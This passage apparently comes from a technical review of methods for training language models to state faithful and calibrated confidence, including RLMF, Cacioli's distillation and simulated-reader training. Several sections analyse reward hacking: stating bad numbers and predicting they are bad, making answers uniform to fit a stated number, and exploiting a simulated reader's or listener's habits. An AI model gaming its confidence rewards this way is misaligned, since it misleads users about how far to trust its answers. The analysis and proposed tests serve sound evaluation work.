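For example, before any of this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered that Joseph Urban was born in Zara and stated a confidence of 0.98. Its other answers named Vienna, Budapest, Ljubljana and several more places, so the consistency was only 0.15. The bracket in the first term is therefore 1 − (0.98 − 0.15)² = 0.31. If the model had stated 0.15, the bracket would have been 1, even though the answer was wrong.

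The first term takes no account of whether an answer is right. A model that gives the same false answer every time gets full marks for stating complete confidence in it. Liu and colleagues therefore add the second term, a Brier score, to limit the loss of calibration that earlier work had found when models became more faithful. Its weight is small. For a one-sentence answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the report with the highest expected reward is

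$$s = \frac{12c + p}{13}$$

In the example of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, suppose the model's consistency equals its internal confidence, which is 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.75 on the hard ones. The best reports are then 0.95 and 0.73. RLCR, which rewards only correctness and calibration, favours reports of 0.9 and 0.5 from the same model.

### Extra weight for accurate self-judgment

In step 4, the model sees its answer again and gives a number $J$ from 0 to 1 for how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The program compares $J$ with $H$, the share of sentences whose stated confidence was within 0.1 of their consistency:

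$$Z = 1-(J-H)^2$$

Training makes an answer more likely when its reward is above the average for its group of 32. If the faithfulness part of the reward is above average, RLMF multiplies the excess by $1+Z$. Suppose that excess is 0.5 and every sentence was within 0.1, so $H = 1$. A self-judgment of 0.9 raises the excess to about 1.0, and a self-judgment of 0.2 raises it to 0.68. RLMF doesn't adjust the faithfulness part when it is below average.

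This restriction removes an easy way to cheat. If the program rewarded $Z$ directly, a model could earn the reward by stating bad numbers and correctly predicting that they were bad. Liu and colleagues saw some tendency toward this when they tried $Z$ as a separate reward.

The researchers also use the model's judgment of its own answers to choose the training questions. The model first answers each candidate question in words, hedging where it is unsure, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the wording matches its confidence. The researchers train on the 1,000 highest-rated and 1,000 lowest-rated questions. Training only on the highest-rated questions left the model overconfident where its consistency was low, and training only on the lowest-rated ones left it underconfident where its consistency was high.

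### How much RLMF improved faithfulness

Liu and colleagues trained four models on PopQA and tested them on ten datasets covering facts, science, maths and other subjects. Their main measure, cMFG*, is a version of cMFG averaged only over the range of consistency a model shows. "Standard RL" in the table means the same training without the extra weight for self-judgment. The Brier scores compare consistency, not stated confidence, with accuracy.

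| Model | cMFG*, original | cMFG*, standard RL | cMFG*, RLMF | Brier, standard RL | Brier, RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

For comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a MetaFaith-style prompt, little or no reasoning, and hedges instead of numbers.

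The scores at the two ends of the consistency scale are better evidence than the average of 0.84 that the stated numbers follow consistency. A model that always states 0.5 can average 0.75. But if the stated numbers were unrelated to consistency, the scores for the lowest and highest tenths of consistency could add up to at most about 1.1, because a number near one end of the scale is far from the other. After standard RL, Llama's two scores were 0.71 and 0.90 on PopQA, which add up to 1.61, and 0.59 and 0.98 on MMLU, which add up to 1.57. So training taught the model to state higher numbers when it answered more consistently, even without the self-judgment step.

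Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improves on standard RL by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen3-8B, which scored lower after standard RL than before training. They note that standard RL often led to garbled responses. For the other three models, the improvement was about 9%.

Even the smaller gain depends on details of the formula. Llama scored 0.77, the same as with standard RL, when the formula used the absolute difference between $J$ and $H$ instead of the squared one. Requiring numbers to be within 0.05 of consistency instead of 0.1 lowered its score to 0.74. The researchers chose the squared version because it scored best on the same ten datasets they use for their main results. They also didn't try replacing $Z$ with a constant or shuffling it between answers, so some of the gain could come from giving above-average answers more weight.

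They found that $Z$ rose during training and took this as a sign of better self-judgment. But $Z$ would also rise if a model always predicted 0.9 while its numbers became more faithful.

The claim that RLMF generalises from one dataset also needs qualifying, because before the reinforcement learning the researchers trained each model on answers drawn from all ten test datasets. They used 1,800 of each model's own answers and labelled every sentence with its measured consistency. This step was meant to teach the format, but it also taught the models what numbers to state on each kind of question. Without it, Qwen3-8B's average score after RLMF was about 0.69 instead of 0.83.

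For the final step, Liu and colleagues sorted hedges by the average probability that people assign to them. The rewriting model received 20 hedges that matched each number, along with instructions about style and audience. Faithfulness hardly changed after rewriting, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85. Three graduate students compared 120 sets of these answers with answers from an earlier training method, which produced sentences such as "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me." They found the RLMF answers more helpful 95% of the time. The students were judging the wording, and nobody tested whether it helped them make better decisions.

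### Measuring faithfulness against calibration

If a model's consistency differs from its accuracy, no report can match both. Even so, the RLMF results don't show a steady trade-off. Compared with standard RL, RLMF raised faithfulness in all four models, while the Brier score worsened in two and improved in two. In an early experiment with Llama on PopQA, removing the calibration reward lowered faithfulness from 0.65 to 0.62 and worsened the Brier score from 0.51 to 0.56. Doubling the weight on faithfulness lowered the faithfulness score to 0.57 and accuracy from 39% to 32%.

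Liu and colleagues' MetaFaith paper compares faithfulness and calibration across datasets and prompts. The correlation between cMFG and the Brier score was positive for all 16 models, ranging from 0.04 to 0.66. Since a higher Brier score is worse, models tended to be more faithful where their consistency was a poorer guide to accuracy. The correlations with ECE ranged from −0.31 to 0.58. These results compare different tasks and prompts, so they don't show that making a model more faithful would make it less calibrated.

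The MetaFaith paper also applied three calibration methods to four models. Temperature scaling changed cMFG by between −0.04 and +0.09. Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model list facts and reflect before it answers, lowered scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29, and SAR, which estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to relevant words, lowered them to 0.10–0.17. The paper concludes that calibration methods can harm faithfulness, but SAR changes how researchers estimate confidence, not how a model words its answer. A score of 0.10 may therefore be mainly due to the new estimates being on a different scale from the hedges.

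Both papers calculate their calibration scores from consistency, so neither measures whether the stated confidence is accurate. A direct test would be to train several versions of the same model, each with a different weight on the calibration reward, and compare each version's stated confidence with both its consistency and its accuracy. If there is a trade-off, the versions that do better on one comparison should do worse on the other.

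### Changing the answers to fit the numbers

A model can also become more faithful by changing how consistently it answers, without learning anything about its uncertainty. Suppose it answers a question 32 times, giving A 24 times and B 8 times, and always states 0.95 confidence. In the faithfulness bracket, an A answer scores 1 − (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.96, and a B answer scores 1 − (0.95 − 0.25)² = 0.51. Training therefore makes A more common, until the model gives it nearly every time and 0.95 is a faithful report.

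The rest of the reward doesn't prevent this. Even if B is right, each B answer earns 8.1 in total before the format score, compared with 11.6 for each A answer. But the model can earn more by stating 0.75 for A, and the first stage of training has already taught it to vary its numbers, so this is a risk rather than a certain outcome.

Training seems to have changed how consistently the models answered. Llama was right about as often after RLMF as after standard RL (41% and 40%), but its Brier score was worse (0.26 against 0.20). Since that score depends only on consistency and accuracy, Llama must have been more consistent on wrong answers after RLMF, less consistent on right ones, or both. Qwen3-8B's score, however, improved at similar accuracy.

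A tester can check for this by comparing the trained model's stated confidence with the original model's consistency on the same held-out questions. If the trained model's stated confidence is 0.95 on a question where the original model's answers split 24 to 8, the new figure fits only because training made the answers more uniform. A betting test would also help, since a model that has only become more uniform may still decline to answer when wrong answers carry a large penalty.

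Consistency can also be a poor target when the model doesn't answer. In one example that Liu and colleagues present as well aligned, the model responds "I do not have the information" about who wrote the film *Blackball*, with a confidence of 0.38. The consistency was 0.35, because many of the other responses named a writer. The two numbers are close, but a user would struggle to interpret 38% confidence in a response that gives no answer.

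### A small model that learned only two numbers

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried a simpler method with a preregistered plan. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli then trained it to give its most common answer to each question, with a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

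As planned, the training set included only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. Almost all of these had a target near 95%, so the model had almost no examples of when to state a low number. On 1,000 held-out questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 after training, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped after this result.

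Cacioli then did an unplanned run on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled confidence targets stayed at chance, so the gain came from matching the targets to the questions. But the model learned to state almost only 5% or 95%, probably because it had answered 85% of the training questions either always correctly or never correctly. It was right 22.3% of the time when it said 5% and 77.1% when it said 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, nearly the same as when the training set contained only right answers, so the wrong answers probably weren't the main cause of the drop.

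These targets measure the model's accuracy, not its self-consistency as the paper's title suggests. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its consistency is 1, but its target is 5%. Cacioli's method therefore trains for accuracy and needs an answer key. The ten-answer signal has an AUROC of 0.999 because it already contains the grades. Training for sincerity would instead count agreeing answers, and would teach the model to state 95% confidence in a falsehood that it always repeats.

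A model could meet Cacioli's targets by learning which topics it usually gets wrong. On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, AUROC was only 0.616, which suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to trivia. To find out whether its stated confidence depends on the answer, a tester could put a different answer in the model's turn and see whether the confidence changes.

### Rewarding what a reader can predict

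*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a model for usefulness by including a reader in the training. The reader sees a paragraph from the model, then forecasts the answer to a related question that the model hasn't seen. The paragraph is linguistically calibrated if it leads the reader to make calibrated forecasts.

They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged them into one, adding confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the merged paragraph would give those probabilities. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly. This stage trains for sincerity, using the consistency of the model's samples as a stand-in for its confidence.

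The second stage trains for the reader's forecasts:

1. A program takes a trivia question with a known answer and turns it into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. The model writes the paragraph.
3. One small network lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and another gives each a probability based on the text. Together they are the simulated reader.
4. The model earns the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer.

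If the reader assigns the true answer a probability of 90%, the reward is −0.11, and if it assigns 5%, the reward is −3.0. This is a proper scoring rule, so the best paragraph leads the reader to the true probabilities. When the model is unsure, it must spread its confidence over several answers, because any answer it leaves out gets a probability of zero.

The simulated reader judges each answer separately, so its probabilities don't have to add up to 1. A paragraph that made it give 100% to every candidate would earn the top score whichever one was correct. Band and colleagues prevent this by subtracting $\lambda$ times the difference between the total and 1, with $\lambda$ above 1. If the probabilities add up to 1, doubling them all raises the score by 0.69, the logarithm of 2, but incurs a penalty of more than 1.

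On held-out trivia questions, crowdworkers' forecasts were much better calibrated with these paragraphs than with paragraphs from a model trained only to be factual, at similar or better accuracy. The forecasts covered a wide range of probabilities, so the calibration didn't come from always stating the average. With simulated readers, the advantage carried over to science and biomedical questions. Adding the reader's score in the second stage improved both calibration and accuracy over the first stage, which relied on consistency alone.

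The experiment measured readers' forecasts, not the decisions they would base on them, so it shows that the text conveys calibrated probabilities to people but not how much it would improve their choices. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore what they already knew, to study people who rely heavily on the model. Readers who use their own knowledge might gain less, or might combine it badly with the text, as in the example of the doctor who instinctively made the same mistakes as the model.

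### Writing for the simulated reader's habits

Training uses a simulated reader in place of people, and a model can learn that reader's habits. Suppose the simulated reader takes "I'm fairly sure" to mean 60%, while people take it to mean 80%. Training will teach the model to use the phrase for answers that are right 60% of the time, and people will trust those answers too much. Band and colleagues limit this problem with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model. Human and simulated forecasts matched closely on trivia, which suggests that the problem wasn't serious there. Their tests on other subjects used only simulated readers, so people would need to repeat those forecasts to rule out a serious problem.

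Vague writing can also make a model look well calibrated, depending on the test. When Band and colleagues had the models write biographies of 500 people and graded every claim, even the first-stage model was more accurate than the one trained to be factual. They attribute this surprising result to a larger share of claims that were imprecise but true. One of their sample biographies says that the model is "certain" that a racing car designer had "a profound impact" on Formula 1. Such a claim is unlikely to be wrong, but it tells the reader little. Asking readers specific questions after they read the text exposes the problem, because a vague paragraph gives them nothing to base a forecast on.

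Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) use a simulated listener in *LACIE*, which favours text that the listener accepts when the answer is right and rejects when it is wrong. The stand-in is now a choice instead of a forecast. If both kinds of success count equally, and the listener accepts an answer with probability $a$, the expected score is

$$pa + (1-p)(1-a) = (1-p) + (2p-1)a$$

This is linear in $a$, so the model does best by sounding fully convincing whenever $p$ is above 0.5 and unconvincing whenever it is below. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then sound as certain as one with a 99% chance. Like the 1/0 report, such text has one listener's stakes built in, in this case a threshold of 0.5. Penalising wrong acceptances more heavily would only move the threshold.

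A model trained this way could also learn signals that only the simulated listener responds to, such as a certain sentence length or a stock phrase that marks doubtful answers. To check for this, a tester could reword the answers, keeping the facts and the strength of the hedges, and show both versions to the listener and to people. If the listener changes its choices and people don't, the model has learned signals that only the listener uses. The tester should also vary how much people lose from an error, since text trained for a decision threshold of one half may not work for those with more to lose.
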